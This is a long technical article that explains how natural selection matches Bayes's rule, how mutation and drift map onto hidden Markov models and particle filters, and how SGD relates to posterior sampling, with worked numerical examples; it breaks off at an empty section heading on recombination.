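# Natural selection as Bayesian updating and stochastic gradient descent as approximate posterior sampling

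## Terms needed to compare selection, Bayesian inference and gradient training

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common in a population. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual method for training a neural network. It adjusts the network's internal numbers in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the network's errors on a few examples. Bayesian inference is a rule for revising the probabilities of competing hypotheses when new data arrive. The equation for selection among competing types has the same form as the Bayesian rule, and some researchers hold that the probability of SGD producing a given network is roughly the probability that Bayesian inference assigns to it.

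A mode of learning is the way a process comes to fit its environment: where its variants come from, what tests them, and which ones survive. If natural selection and gradient training can both be written as inference, are they the same mode of learning? The question comes from rankings of minds by how they test hypotheses, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's Tower of Generate and Test. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes the tower as starting with creatures that adapt only by mutation and selection, followed by trial-and-error learners, then creatures that try out options internally, and finally creatures that draw on the discoveries of others.

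For natural selection, the dispute is mostly about how much it matters that the equations match. Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, argues that selection is Bayesian inference because it involves a Bayesian update, and any process that involves one is Bayesian inference by definition. This argument depends mostly on the definition. According to *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012), the analogy as it stood then offered "little more than a match of labels". Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, accepts the match but denies that evolution is best understood as learning.

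### Bayes's rule

Bayes Bits Brains' *Bayes' rule & KL divergence*, an online tutorial, has a convenient example. A detective holds a coin that is either fair or weighted so that it lands heads only a quarter of the time. Before flipping it, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the coin is fair. She flips it once and gets heads. Bayes's rule gives her new probability for each hypothesis H:

P(H | data) = P(H) × P(data | H) / P(data)

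P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the flip. P(data | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. P(data) is the evidence, the average of the likelihoods weighted by the priors. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The result, P(H | data), is the posterior.

For the fair coin, prior times likelihood is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. For the weighted coin, it is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The evidence is the sum, 5/12, so the posterior probability of a fair coin is (1/3) / (5/12) = 4/5.

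The same calculation is shorter in odds. The prior odds are 2:1 in favour of the fair coin, and heads is twice as likely from the fair coin as from the weighted one, so multiplying 2:1 by 2:1 gives posterior odds of 4:1. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so the posterior would be the same if both were ten times smaller. The posterior after one flip is the prior for the next. If the detective's flips are heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, she multiplies her prior odds by 2 for each head and by 2/3 for each tail, and ends with a probability of about 70% for the fair coin.

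### Populations of types

A type is a heritable variant in a population, such as a genotype. The frequency of a type is its share of the population. Frequencies sum to 1, as probabilities do, and *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) treats the frequency of a type as the probability that a single individual belongs to it.

The fitness of a type, written f, is the expected number of offspring of an individual of that type. Mean fitness is the average over the population. If three-quarters of the individuals leave two offspring each on average and the other quarter leave four, mean fitness is 2.5. As with likelihoods, only the ratios between fitnesses affect the types' frequencies, so a good year that doubles everyone's offspring gives no type an advantage. The replicator equation calculates the next generation's frequencies from this generation's and has the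 same form as Bayes's rule.

Real populations are finite, so each generation is a sample from the one before, and the frequencies of types also change by chance. Biologists call this change drift. Suchow, Bourgin and Griffiths, in *Evolution in Mind*, describe a simple model of it, the Moran process, in which a copy of one randomly chosen individual replaces another individual at every step. If it runs long enough, the process always reaches fixation, the point at which the whole population belongs to one type.

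Now suppose that new mutations occur, but so rarely that each one dies out or reaches fixation before the next appears. Almost all the time, nearly every member of the population has the same type, so that type alone describes the population well enough. The type changes occasionally, when a mutation reaches fixation.

### Training by gradient steps

A neural network computes an output from an input using a long list θ of adjustable numbers, called its weights. Training requires a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are bad. With n training examples, the loss L(θ) is the average of the losses ℓᵢ(θ) on the individual examples.

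The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving every weight a little way against its slope lowers the loss. Computing the slopes over all n examples at every step would be expensive, so SGD picks a random batch of B examples and uses their average gradient instead:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × [average of ∇ℓᵢ(θ(old)) over the batch]

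The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The batch gradient equals the true gradient on average, but any one batch gives a somewhat wrong direction. This randomness is why the method is called stochastic.

A network with a single weight w shows the effect of choosing batches at random. Suppose there are three training examples with target values 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is half the squared distance between w and the target. The slope on an example is then w minus its target, and the average loss is lowest at w = 3. The learning rate η is 0.1, and each batch holds one example. Starting from 0, the weight moves to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6, depending on the example, and always toward 3. At w = 3 the true gradient is zero, but the next step still takes the weight to 2.8, 2.9 or 3.3. With a fixed learning rate, the weight never settles. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient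 Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, describe the general pattern, in which SGD with a constant learning rate first moves toward an optimum and then bounces around near it.

The loss connects this procedure to Bayes's rule. Suppose that the network assigns probabilities to data, so that each setting of the weights is a hypothesis. One common choice of loss, which Mandt and colleagues use, is

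ℓᵢ(θ) = −ln P(exampleᵢ | θ) − (1/n) × ln P(θ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Add this up over all n examples and the total is −ln(likelihood × prior). The weights with the lowest loss are therefore the weights with the highest posterior probability. This is a fact about the loss, whatever method one uses to minimise it. A method that goes straight to the lowest point and stops there finds the peak of the posterior and gives no idea of how wide the peak is. Claims that SGD does something Bayesian have to be about the bouncing.

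### Entropy, KL divergence and temperature

The surprisal of an event with probability p is log(1/p), so rarer events have higher surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and a fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit. The entropy of a distribution is its average surprisal, and it measures how spread out the distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 75% of the time has about 0.81 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has zero.

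The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly a distribution q stands in for a distribution p:

KL(p, q) = sum over outcomes of p × log(p / q)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the detective's coin is the weighted one (p) and the rival hypothesis is a fair coin (q), the sum is 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5) + 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5), or 0.19 bits. That is the average evidence she gains per flip, so she needs about five flips to gain one bit, which doubles the odds in favour of the true hypothesis. Swapping p and q gives 0.21 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mandt and colleagues use it to measure how far the distribution of SGD's weights is from a posterior.

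The Boltzmann distribution comes from physics. A system in contact with surroundings at temperature T is found in a state of energy E with probability

p proportional to exp(−E/T)

in units where temperature and energy share a scale. Low-energy states are the more probable ones, and T sets by how much. The formula applies to anything with a number attached, including hypotheses. Give each of the detective's two hypotheses, after her first head, the energy −ln(prior × likelihood). At T = 1 the exponential undoes the logarithm, and the Boltzmann distribution is exactly the posterior, with odds of 4:1. At any other temperature the odds are 4 to the power 1/T.

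| Temperature T | Fair coin, Boltzmann distribution | Fair coin, tempered posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 89% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 59% | 70% |
| very large | 50% | 67% |

The last column gives the tempered posterior, which is similar to the Boltzmann distribution but raises only the likelihood to the power 1/T, leaving the prior unchanged. Lowering T concentrates both distributions on the better hypothesis. Raising T moves the Boltzmann distribution towards an even split, because the prior and the data both lose influence, but moves the tempered posterior back towards the prior of two-thirds, because only the data lose influence.

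Both distributions also solve a trade-off. Among all distributions over the states, the Boltzmann distribution has the lowest value of average energy minus T times entropy. It gives up some energy in return for spread, and T is the price. The tempered posterior has a matching property, for which *Bio-inspired feedback-circuit implementation of discrete, free energy optimizing, winner-take-all computations* gives the formula: it maximises the average log-likelihood minus T times its KL divergence from the prior. (The "temperature parameter" in that formula multiplies the log-likelihood, so it is 1/T in the notation used here.)

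The detective's example shows this at T = 1. If she ignores the flip and keeps her prior, the quantity is −0.92. If she becomes certain that the coin is fair, it is −1.10, because certainty is far from her prior. Her posterior of 80% gives −0.88, and no other distribution does better. Free fitness, a quantity from the theory of finite populations, is built the same way, with log fitness in place of log-likelihood and population size in the role of 1/T.

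### One step or the long run

A Markov chain is a process that moves at random from state to state, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Its stationary distribution is the distribution over states that a further step leaves unchanged. Under fairly mild conditions, the chain's distribution approaches the stationary one from any starting point. The single weight above is an example. Whether it starts at 0 or at 100, after enough steps it will wander around 3, typically at a distance of about 0.5.

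Statisticians build such chains on purpose to draw samples from distributions they cannot compute directly. The best-known method is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which Suchow and colleagues also describe. In the detective's problem after the first head, the algorithm starts with a marker on one of the two hypotheses. At each step, the marker moves to the other hypothesis if that one has a higher prior times likelihood. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the other hypothesis's prior times likelihood divided by the current one's, which is 1/4 for a move from the fair coin to the weighted coin. The marker therefore stays on the fair-coin hypothesis for four steps on average and leaves the weighted-coin hypothesis after one. In the long run, it spends 80% of its time on the fair-coin hypothesis.

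The two 80% figures mean different things. The detective assigns a probability to each hypothesis at once, and one application of Bayes's rule changes the whole distribution. The marker is in only one place at a time. Its 80% is the share of time it spends in a given place over a long run, or the share of many such markers that would be there at some late moment, so a single look at it would reveal very little.

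Comparing selection with Bayes's rule means asking whether the rule that takes the whole distribution over types from one generation to the next matches the rule that turns a prior into a posterior. Every type is present in the population, its current frequency is its prior probability, and one can answer the question with algebra.

The claim that SGD approximates posterior sampling is about whether the probabilities of where a training run will be after a long time match a posterior. A run has one setting of its weights at any moment, just as a nearly uniform population has one type, so it contains no distribution for Bayes's rule to update. The match depends on the shape of the noise, the learning rate and whether training lasts long enough for the starting point to stop mattering. Once a chain has reached its stationary distribution, its state no longer depends on where it started, so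 its earlier state cannot serve as the prior. The prior has to come from elsewhere, such as a term in the loss or, in a population, the pattern of mutation.

Whether each step of a process follows Bayes's rule and whether its end state resembles a draw from a posterior are separate questions, though people often confuse them because both involve a posterior. A proof that selection follows Bayes's rule from one generation to the next would not show where a small population will be after a million generations. Similarly, evidence that SGD's final weights resemble draws from a posterior would not show that any single SGD step is a Bayesian update. An argument that selection and SGD are alike because both are Bayesian therefore uses "Bayesian" in two senses. A like-for-like comparison would pair a training run with a small population that holds one type at a time.

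## How selection among fixed types follows Bayes's rule

The match between selection and Bayes's rule comes from counting offspring. Take a population in which every type breeds true and which is so large that chance evens out. (Mutation and drift break these two conditions, and the next section deals with them.) Write Nᵢ for the number of individuals of type i and fᵢ for the type's fitness. The next generation then contains

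Nᵢ(new) = fᵢ × Nᵢ

individuals of that type. The frequency of the type is xᵢ = Nᵢ/N, where N is the size of the whole population. The new total is the sum of all the fⱼNⱼ, which equals N times the mean fitness f̄. Dividing the new count by the new total cancels N and leaves the replicator equation:

xᵢ(new) = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄

Bayes's rule has the same form, term by term.

| Selection | Bayesian inference |
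|---|---|
| Frequency of type i, xᵢ | Prior, P(Hᵢ) |
| Fitness of type i, fᵢ | Likelihood, P(data given Hᵢ) |
| Mean fitness, f̄ | Evidence, P(data) |
| New frequency of type i | Posterior, P(Hᵢ given data) |

Mean fitness is a weighted average, like the evidence in Bayes's rule. Dividing by mean fitness makes the new frequencies sum to 1, just as dividing by the evidence makes the posterior probabilities sum to 1. The online notes *information geometry 8* describe each allele, or variant of a gene, as a hypothesis about how to survive.

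### Two generations in numbers

Suppose a population of 1,000 has three types, A, B and C, with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitnesses 1, 2 and 4.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 (0.5) | 300 (0.3) | 200 (0.2) | 1,000 |
| After one generation | 500 (0.263) | 600 (0.316) | 800 (0.421) | 1,900 |
| After two generations | 500 (0.102) | 1,200 (0.245) | 3,200 (0.653) | 4,900 |

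Mean fitness is 1.9 in the first generation and 2.58 in the second. The number of type A individuals never falls, but their share of the population drops from a half to a tenth. Type B gains share in the first generation because its fitness of 2 is just above the mean. It loses share in the second because the spread of C has raised the mean above 2.

Over the two generations, the population grew by a factor of 1.9 × 2.58 = 4.9. The Bayesian evidence for two observations is the same product, the evidence for the first times the evidence for the second given the first. Weighting the squared fitnesses by the starting frequencies gives the same factor in one step: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 4.9. The logarithm of this factor, ln 4.9 = 1.59, is the log evidence.

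A fitness can exceed 1 but a probability cannot, so the fitnesses need rescaling before they can be treated as probabilities. Dividing them all by 4 gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which are valid likelihoods and lead to the same frequencies. The evidence is then 4.9/16, or 0.306, so log growth equals log evidence plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. A population that started with equal shares of the three types would have grown by a factor of 7 in the same two generations. The ratio 7/4.9, about 1.43, is the Bayes factor between the two priors, the factor by which the data favour equal shares over the original prior.

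### Where the posterior goes when every hypothesis is wrong

The statistician Cosma Shalizi and Harper independently published the match between selection and Bayes's rule. Shalizi recalls in a blog post, *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009), that he noticed it in 2003, after a talk about combining many classifiers using weights that fall exponentially with the number of errors each one makes. He realised that a very large genetic algorithm without mutation would produce the same weights, and then that the argument also worked for Bayes's rule. He published the match in an appendix to a paper, *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009). Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, reached it from evolutionary game theory, which studies populations where a type's success depends on the types it meets.

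The match between selection and Bayes's rule takes a few lines of algebra. Shalizi's theorems are much harder, and they address the statistical question of what happens to the posterior in the long run if none of the hypotheses is true. For each hypothesis he defines a divergence rate, which is the KL divergence per observation between the true process and the hypothesis. Under his conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis or hypotheses with the lowest rate. The probability of any other hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a speed equal to the gap between its rate and the lowest one.

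Suppose the detective is choosing between a fair coin and one that lands heads a quarter of the time, but the coin in fact lands heads 40% of the time. The divergence is 0.029 bits per flip for the fair coin and 0.078 bits for the weighted one, a gap of 0.049 bits. After 100 flips with 40 heads, the evidence favours the fair coin by 4.9 bits, or about 30 to 1. As she keeps flipping, she becomes more certain that the coin is fair, which is false but closer to the truth than the alternative.

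A type's long-run success depends on its average log fitness. Fitness can vary from one generation to the next, as the likelihood does from flip to flip, but the population still comes to consist of the types with the highest average, provided that the averages converge.

Shalizi's first version of the proof implied that Bayesian updating always converges to the right answer, which he knew to be false. The proof failed because some hypotheses fit the data well for a long time before they fail. His example is a model that has memorised the first 13,127 observations and predicts that they will repeat forever. It fits perfectly until the data fail to repeat, and by then another model has memorised the first 26,254. His theorems therefore require a prior that gives very little weight to such hypotheses. This requirement can't be checked from the prior alone, because it also depends on the process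 that generates the data.

Even when the conditions hold, the posterior may never converge. Shalizi considers a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s only come in runs of even length. The hypotheses are models that predict the next symbol from the last k symbols, for every finite k, and that never rule any symbol out. All of them are wrong, because once a run of 1s fills the last k symbols, those symbols don't show whether its length so far is odd or even. Models with a larger k always do better, so the posterior keeps moving to larger k. Its predictions still converge on the true probabilities, but it always gives a positive probability to a single 1 between two 0s, which never occurs.

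### Continuous time

If births happen all the time and not in separate generations, each type has a growth rate rᵢ, the logarithm of its fitness per generation. The replicator equation becomes

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the mean growth rate. Dividing both sides by xᵢ shows that the logarithm of a type's frequency changes at the rate rᵢ − r̄. For any two types, the mean drops out of the comparison, and the log odds between them change at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates. Log odds accumulate in Bayesian updating in the same way. In the three-type example, the odds of C against A start at 0.4 and reach 1.6 after one generation and 6.4 after two, a factor of 4 each time, whether one uses the continuous equation or the discrete one.

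Harper uses the continuous form to connect selection with KL divergence. If C is going to take over, the divergence between the final population (all C) and the present one is −ln of C's present frequency. It falls from 1.61 to 0.86 to 0.43 over the two generations. The general result concerns an evolutionarily stable state, a mixture of types that does better in any slightly different population than that population does on average. Call the mixture x̂. The calculation has two steps:

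d/dt KL(x̂, x) = −(sum over types of x̂ᵢ × d ln xᵢ/dt)
= −(mean growth rate of the mixture x̂ in the present population − r̄)

The quantity in the last bracket is positive by the definition of a stable state, so the divergence falls while the population is near x̂ but not at it. Harper calls the divergence potential information, meaning the information the population has yet to gain through selection.

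Harper also states the result for separate generations, but that proof applies Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a logarithm to the logarithm of an average, in the wrong direction. The result fails in some games. One is rock-paper-scissors with a fitness of 3.1 for a win, 2 for a tie and 1 for a loss, where the stable state is an even split. If the starting frequencies are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, one generation raises the divergence from 0.0095 to 0.0102. In continuous time the population spirals in towards the even split, but when it changes by a whole generation in one step, it overshoots.

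### Fitness that depends on the other types

Evolutionary games also show that the rule for selection is more general than Bayes's rule. Suppose two types of animal compete for food, hawks that fight and doves that give way. A hawk's fitness is 1 against another hawk and 4 against a dove, while a dove's is 2 against a hawk and 3 against another dove. If hawks are 10% of the population, their average fitness is 3.7 and the doves' is 2.9, so the hawks spread. If hawks are 90%, their average fitness is 1.3 and the doves' is 2.1, so the hawks decline. The population settles at half hawks and half doves, where both types have an average fitness of 2.5.

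In Bayesian terms, the hawks would be a hypothesis that gains support when few people hold it and loses support once most people do. No likelihood behaves this way, because it stays the same however many people believe the hypothesis or how strongly. Bayesian updating is therefore the special case of the replicator equation in which fitness does not depend on the types' frequencies. Shalizi calls it an "extra simple case" in the appendix, and Harper makes the same point.

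Any single generation of the hawks and doves still looks like a Bayesian update, with 3.7 and 2.9 (suitably scaled) as the likelihoods, but a series of generations does not. Two detectives with different priors who watch the same flips multiply their odds by the same factors, so the data eventually overwhelm the difference in their priors. In two populations that start with different shares of hawks, the odds change by different factors from the first generation. Both populations still approach the same mix of hawks and doves, so further generations never eliminate either type.

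### Fitness as a model of the environment

So far fitness has been a bare number, and nothing has settled what the "data" are. Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, propose to define the fitness of a type s when the environment is in state e as

f(s, e) = α(e) × P(e given s)

where P(e given s) is the probability that the type, treated as a statistical model of its environment, assigns to that state. The factor α(e) is the same for every type, so it affects the growth of the population and drops out of the frequencies. The aim is to repair the usual definition of fitness as reproductive success, which they consider circular: the types that reproduce more are fitter, and the fitter types are those that reproduce more. It also misclassifies bad luck. A well-camouflaged butterfly that happens to be eaten before it breeds would have a fitness of zero.

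The definition leads to a neat formula for the long-run growth rate of a type:

growth rate = ln α − entropy of the environment − KL(true environment, the type's model of it)

Only the last term differs between types, so the type with the most accurate model grows fastest, which agrees with Shalizi's theorems. Bettencourt and colleagues illustrate their approach with two tasks and two environmental states. An individual has a fitness of 2 if its task suits the state and 1/2 if it does not, so α is 2.5 and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose that state 1 occurs at random in 70% of generations. We can add a third type to theirs, a hedger that assigns five-sixths of its offspring to task 1 and one-sixth to task 0, giving it a fitness of 1.75 in state 1 and 0.75 in state 0.

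| Type | Probability it assigns to state 1 | KL divergence from the environment | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in task 1 | 0.8 | 0.028 | 0.277 |
| Specialist in task 0 | 0.2 | 0.583 | −0.277 |
| Hedger | 0.7 | 0 | 0.305 |

The hedger's model is exactly right, and it wins. If there is no hedger, the specialist in task 1 takes over.

Bettencourt and colleagues conclude instead that, with two specialists, the population's proportions come to match the environment's, with 70% of individuals on task 1. More generally, they claim that selection maximises the mutual information between the population and its environment (how much one can learn about either from the other). But their derivation keeps the environment in one state until the matching type has taken over, and only then averages across the states. In the replicator equation, the frequencies carry over from one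 state to the next. Each generation in state 1 multiplies the odds of the task 1 specialist by 4 and each generation in state 0 divides them by 4, so with 70% of generations in state 1 the odds grow without limit. Once only one type is left, the mutual information is zero. The growth formula still holds, but the claim that the population matches its environment does not hold for fixed types.

The repair of the circularity is also only partial. In the task example, Bettencourt and colleagues calculate the probabilities from the rewards, which are the fitnesses, so the likelihood adds nothing to the offspring counts. They list direct measurement of the relation between types and environments as future work. If biologists could make such measurements without counting offspring, the definition would have real content. *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows what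 a physical basis might look like. In its model, organisms extract work from a system whose states have certain probabilities, and each type's way of extracting work amounts to a set of probabilities for those states. If organisms reproduce in proportion to the free energy they turn into work, the population updates by Bayes's rule.

For games, Bettencourt and colleagues treat the partner as the environment. A hawk's fitness in one encounter then depends only on the type it meets, so a likelihood can represent it. The frequencies of the types still affect the data, because the proportion of hawks in the population determines how often anyone meets one.

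### Which games fit

Only some games have payoffs that can serve as likelihoods in this way. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) uses the continuous equation to model one agent planning its move against another, with strategies in place of types and expected payoff as the growth rate. The equation performs Bayesian updating only if each strategy corresponds to a hypothesis about the opponent and each payoff is the log-probability that this hypothesis assigns to one of the opponent's actions, up to a constant shared by all payoffs against that action. The constant is allowed because it doesn't change the differences between growth rates.

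The Prisoner's Dilemma fails this test. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If these were log-probabilities up to a constant, exponentiating them would give numbers proportional to probabilities. Cooperation gets about 20 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while defection gets about 148 and 2.7. Each strategy's two numbers would have to sum to 1 after rescaling, but defection's are larger against both opponents and any rescaling applies equally to both strategies, so defection's sum is always larger. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same obstacle arises whenever one strategy dominates another, meaning that it does at least as well against every action and better against some. Dominance is the only obstacle in games with two strategies, but with three or more,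 some games without a dominated strategy also fail.

The same obstacle applies to defining fitness as a likelihood, since one type may do better than another in every state of the environment. Adding a state that never occurs gets round this, because the worse type's missing probability can go there. The example with types A, B and C needs the extra state because those types lived in one unchanging environment, and a model with only one state would have to give it a probability of 1. A then becomes a hypothesis that gives a probability of 3/4 to something that never happens. The algebra works, but it is hard to see A as a model of anything in its surroundings.

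Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine a different payoff rule, proposed by Ay and Erb in 2005, that can be interpreted as Bayesian in every game. It treats a strategy's payoffs as the numbers of times the opponent will take each action, and scores the strategy by the log-likelihood of those counts. Outcomes are much the same as before in games without a dominant strategy, but they reverse in games with one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperation scores at least 1.91 higher than defection whatever the opponent is likely to do, so cooperation takes over. This happens because larger payoffs mean more predicted events, and each additional event makes the whole prediction less probable. In the Harmony game, where cooperation is the dominant strategy, the same rule leads to mutual defection.

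The reversal also depends on leaving out the term in the likelihood that counts the possible orders of the events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate that including this term would favour defection by 1.79 in this game, not quite enough to cancel cooperation's lead. Adding 20 to every payoff doesn't change the dynamics when the term is left out. When it is included, the term then favours defection by 1.98, and cooperation no longer leads everywhere.

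## What mutation, chance and recombination do to the Bayesian reading

The match between selection and Bayes's rule assumed that every type breeds true and that the population is too large for chance to matter. Real organisms make copying errors and live in finite populations, and many inherit a mix of genes from two parents.

### Mutation as a change in a hidden state

With mutation, a parent of one type can have offspring of another. Bayes's rule has no step that turns one hypothesis into another, so one generation of selection and mutation is not a single Bayesian update. Ömer Deniz Akyıldız, in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, matches it instead to inference in a hidden Markov model, where an unobserved state changes at random and each step produces an observation that depends on that state.

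The detective's problem becomes a hidden Markov model if someone may swap her coin between flips. Suppose that between flips a fair coin has a 10% chance of being replaced by a weighted one, and a weighted coin has a 20% chance of being replaced by a fair one. After each flip, she updates on the result by Bayes's rule and then adjusts her probabilities for a possible swap.

In the matching population, type A stands for the fair coin and type B for the weighted one. Heads is twice as likely from the fair coin, so A has a fitness of 2 and B a fitness of 1. A mutation matrix K takes the place of the swaps:

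| | Offspring of type A | Offspring of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Parent of type A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Parent of type B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The replicator-mutator equation combines the two half-steps:

xᵢ(new) = sum over parent types j of (xⱼ × fⱼ / f̄) × Kⱼᵢ

The bracket is the replicator equation, and K then moves some of each type's offspring to the other type. If A's share starts at 2/3, selection raises it to 0.8, the same update the detective made after the first head. Mutation then lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

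| | Frequency of A | Frequency of B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| After selection | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| After mutation | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| After selection | 0.864 | 0.136 |
| After mutation | 0.805 | 0.195 |
| Long run, after selection | 0.912 | 0.088 |
| Long run, after mutation | 0.839 | 0.161 |

A constant environment corresponds to a coin that lands heads every time. If the coin were never swapped, the detective would become almost certain that it is fair. But because it may have been swapped since the last flip, her confidence never rises above 91%.

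The frequencies after mutation are her predictions for the next flip. The frequencies after selection are her beliefs about the coin once she has seen the result, which statisticians call the filtering distribution. Akyıldız therefore reads the usual equation as a prediction rule and obtains a filtering rule by putting mutation before selection. Iacovacci calls the two orders equivalent, but this is true only of the whole sequence. Selection and mutation alternate either way, so counting the population at the same stage gives the same frequencies. After one full generation from the same starting point, however, the frequency of A is 0.76 with selection first and 0.80 with mutation first.

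Mutation also makes the population forget its starting frequencies. If A starts at 0.1 instead of its starting frequency above, its initial odds against B are 1:9 instead of 2:1, an 18-fold difference. Under pure selection, the odds in the two populations would always differ 18-fold. With mutation, the difference falls to about 1.2-fold after five generations. Akyıldız concludes that evolution in this model is more like tracking than learning, by which he means estimating the fixed parameters of a statistical model. Many filters forget the past exponentially fast, so only recent environments may matter. He would still call it tracking if the mutation rates adapted to the environment.

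Forgetting is useful if the environment changes. Suppose there are two types, each of which doubles every generation in the environment that suits it and halves in the other, and the environment switches every ten generations. Without mutation, an evenly mixed population returns to its original size after twenty generations. If 10% of each type's offspring belong to the other type, the population eventually grows about 68-fold every ten generations, because enough of the unsuited type survives to take over after a switch. In the constant environment of the coin example, mutation slows growth. The population grows 1.84-fold per generation in the long run, whereas a population of A alone would double without mutation.

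Population growth again measures the Bayesian evidence, so Akyıldız suggests using the evidence to compare mutation mechanisms on a given fitness landscape. He writes the evidence as the sum of the mean fitnesses over the generations, but it should be their product.

### Ten individuals as ten samples

The frequencies so far have been exact, as if the population were infinite. In the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model of a finite population, Np new individuals replace the whole population every generation. Each copies a randomly chosen parent, and under selection a parent's chance of being chosen is proportional to its fitness.

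Statisticians use an algorithm called the particle filter when a posterior is too hard to compute exactly. It starts with a set of hypotheses, called particles, drawn from the prior. When data arrive, each particle gets a weight proportional to the likelihood of the data under that hypothesis. The algorithm then draws a new set of particles from the old one, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight. Suchow and colleagues point out that this is formally the Wright–Fisher model with selection, with particles as individuals and weights as fitnesses. *Bayes and Darwin* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2022) also describes the two as algorithmically equivalent.

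Suppose a population has seven individuals of type A and three of type B, with fitnesses 2 and 1 as before. Each of the ten offspring comes from one spin of a wheel with 17 equal slots, two for each A parent and one for each B parent. The exact posterior for A is 14/17, or about 82%. A population of ten cannot have exactly that share of A, and ten spins often miss even the nearest possible share, 80%.

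| Number of A among the ten offspring | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14% |
| 9 | 31% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 7 | 17% |
| 6 or fewer | 8% |

The average number of A is 8.2, so the sampling is right on average. But in a quarter of cases A's frequency stays the same or falls, even though A is twice as fit. The typical error in A's frequency is 12 percentage points with ten individuals and 0.4 points with ten thousand.

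B disappears in 14% of cases. Exact Bayesian updating never reduces a hypothesis's probability to zero unless the data rule it out, so a detective who had wrongly dismissed the weighted coin could still come back to it. A population that has lost B can regain it only through mutation. With the mutation matrix above, ten individuals of type A have a 65% chance of producing at least one B in the next generation. Mutation corresponds to the step in particle filters for hidden Markov models that moves each particle at random according to the transition probabilities.

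Chance also changes the population when A and B are equally fit. The data then favour neither hypothesis, so the exact posterior stays at 70% for A. The ten individuals still drift until they are all the same type, which is B in three runs out of ten. Suchow and colleagues use this drift as a model of forgetting. While a person looks at an object, the evidence about its shape is strong. Once the object is gone, no new evidence arrives and the particles that represent it only drift. A filter with 48 particles, in which a memory becomes inaccessible when it falls below a minimum number of particles, fits data on how many objects people remember as time passes.

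A statistician can reduce this noise by storing the weights and resampling only when a few particles have most of the weight. Organisms in the Wright–Fisher model cannot store weights, because fitness has an effect only through the number of offspring.

Czégel and colleagues also suggest that the frequencies in a population of replicators optimally encode the regularities of a changing environment to predict future environments. For a filter, optimal encoding would require a large population, fitnesses proportional to the true likelihoods, and mutation rates that match how often the environment changes. A filter with the wrong transition probabilities still works, but predicts less accurately. In *From Bayes to Darwin*, Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues (2025) use the equivalence in the other direction. They start from pairs of units that pass on noisy information without heredity, and model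 how Darwinian evolution could emerge when selection favours collectives that infer the statistics of their environment.

### Groups as higher-level hypotheses

Selection can also act on groups and on the individuals inside them at the same time. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* (2019) interprets this as inference in a hierarchical model, where each hypothesis specifies a group and a type within it.

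Suppose half of a population lives in group X, where 80% of individuals cooperate, and half in group Y, where 20% do. Cheats do better than cooperators within each group, but everyone does better in X than in Y.

| | Share before | Fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators in X | 0.40 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Cheats in X | 0.10 | 4 | 0.16 |
| Cooperators in Y | 0.10 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Cheats in Y | 0.40 | 2 | 0.32 |

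The replicator equation applies to the four combinations, with a mean fitness of 2.5. Group X's share rises from 0.5 to 0.64. Bayes's rule gives the same result if each group's mean fitness, 3.2 in X and 1.8 in Y, is treated as its likelihood. A group's mean fitness is thus the evidence for a higher-level hypothesis, averaged over the lower-level ones. Cooperators fall from 80% to 75% of X and from 20% to 11% of Y, but rise from 50% to 52% of the whole population because the group with more cooperators grew faster.

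Major transitions in individuality, such as from single cells to multicellular bodies, fit the same scheme. Choosing how many levels a statistical model should have is called structure learning, and Bayesians prefer the model with the higher evidence. In the evolutionary version, a new level emerges if replicators have a higher average fitness in a collective than on their own.

The example is a Bayesian update for only one generation, for the same reason as with hawks and doves. If cooperators improve life in X, fitness there falls as cheats spread.

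### Recombination as a sampler

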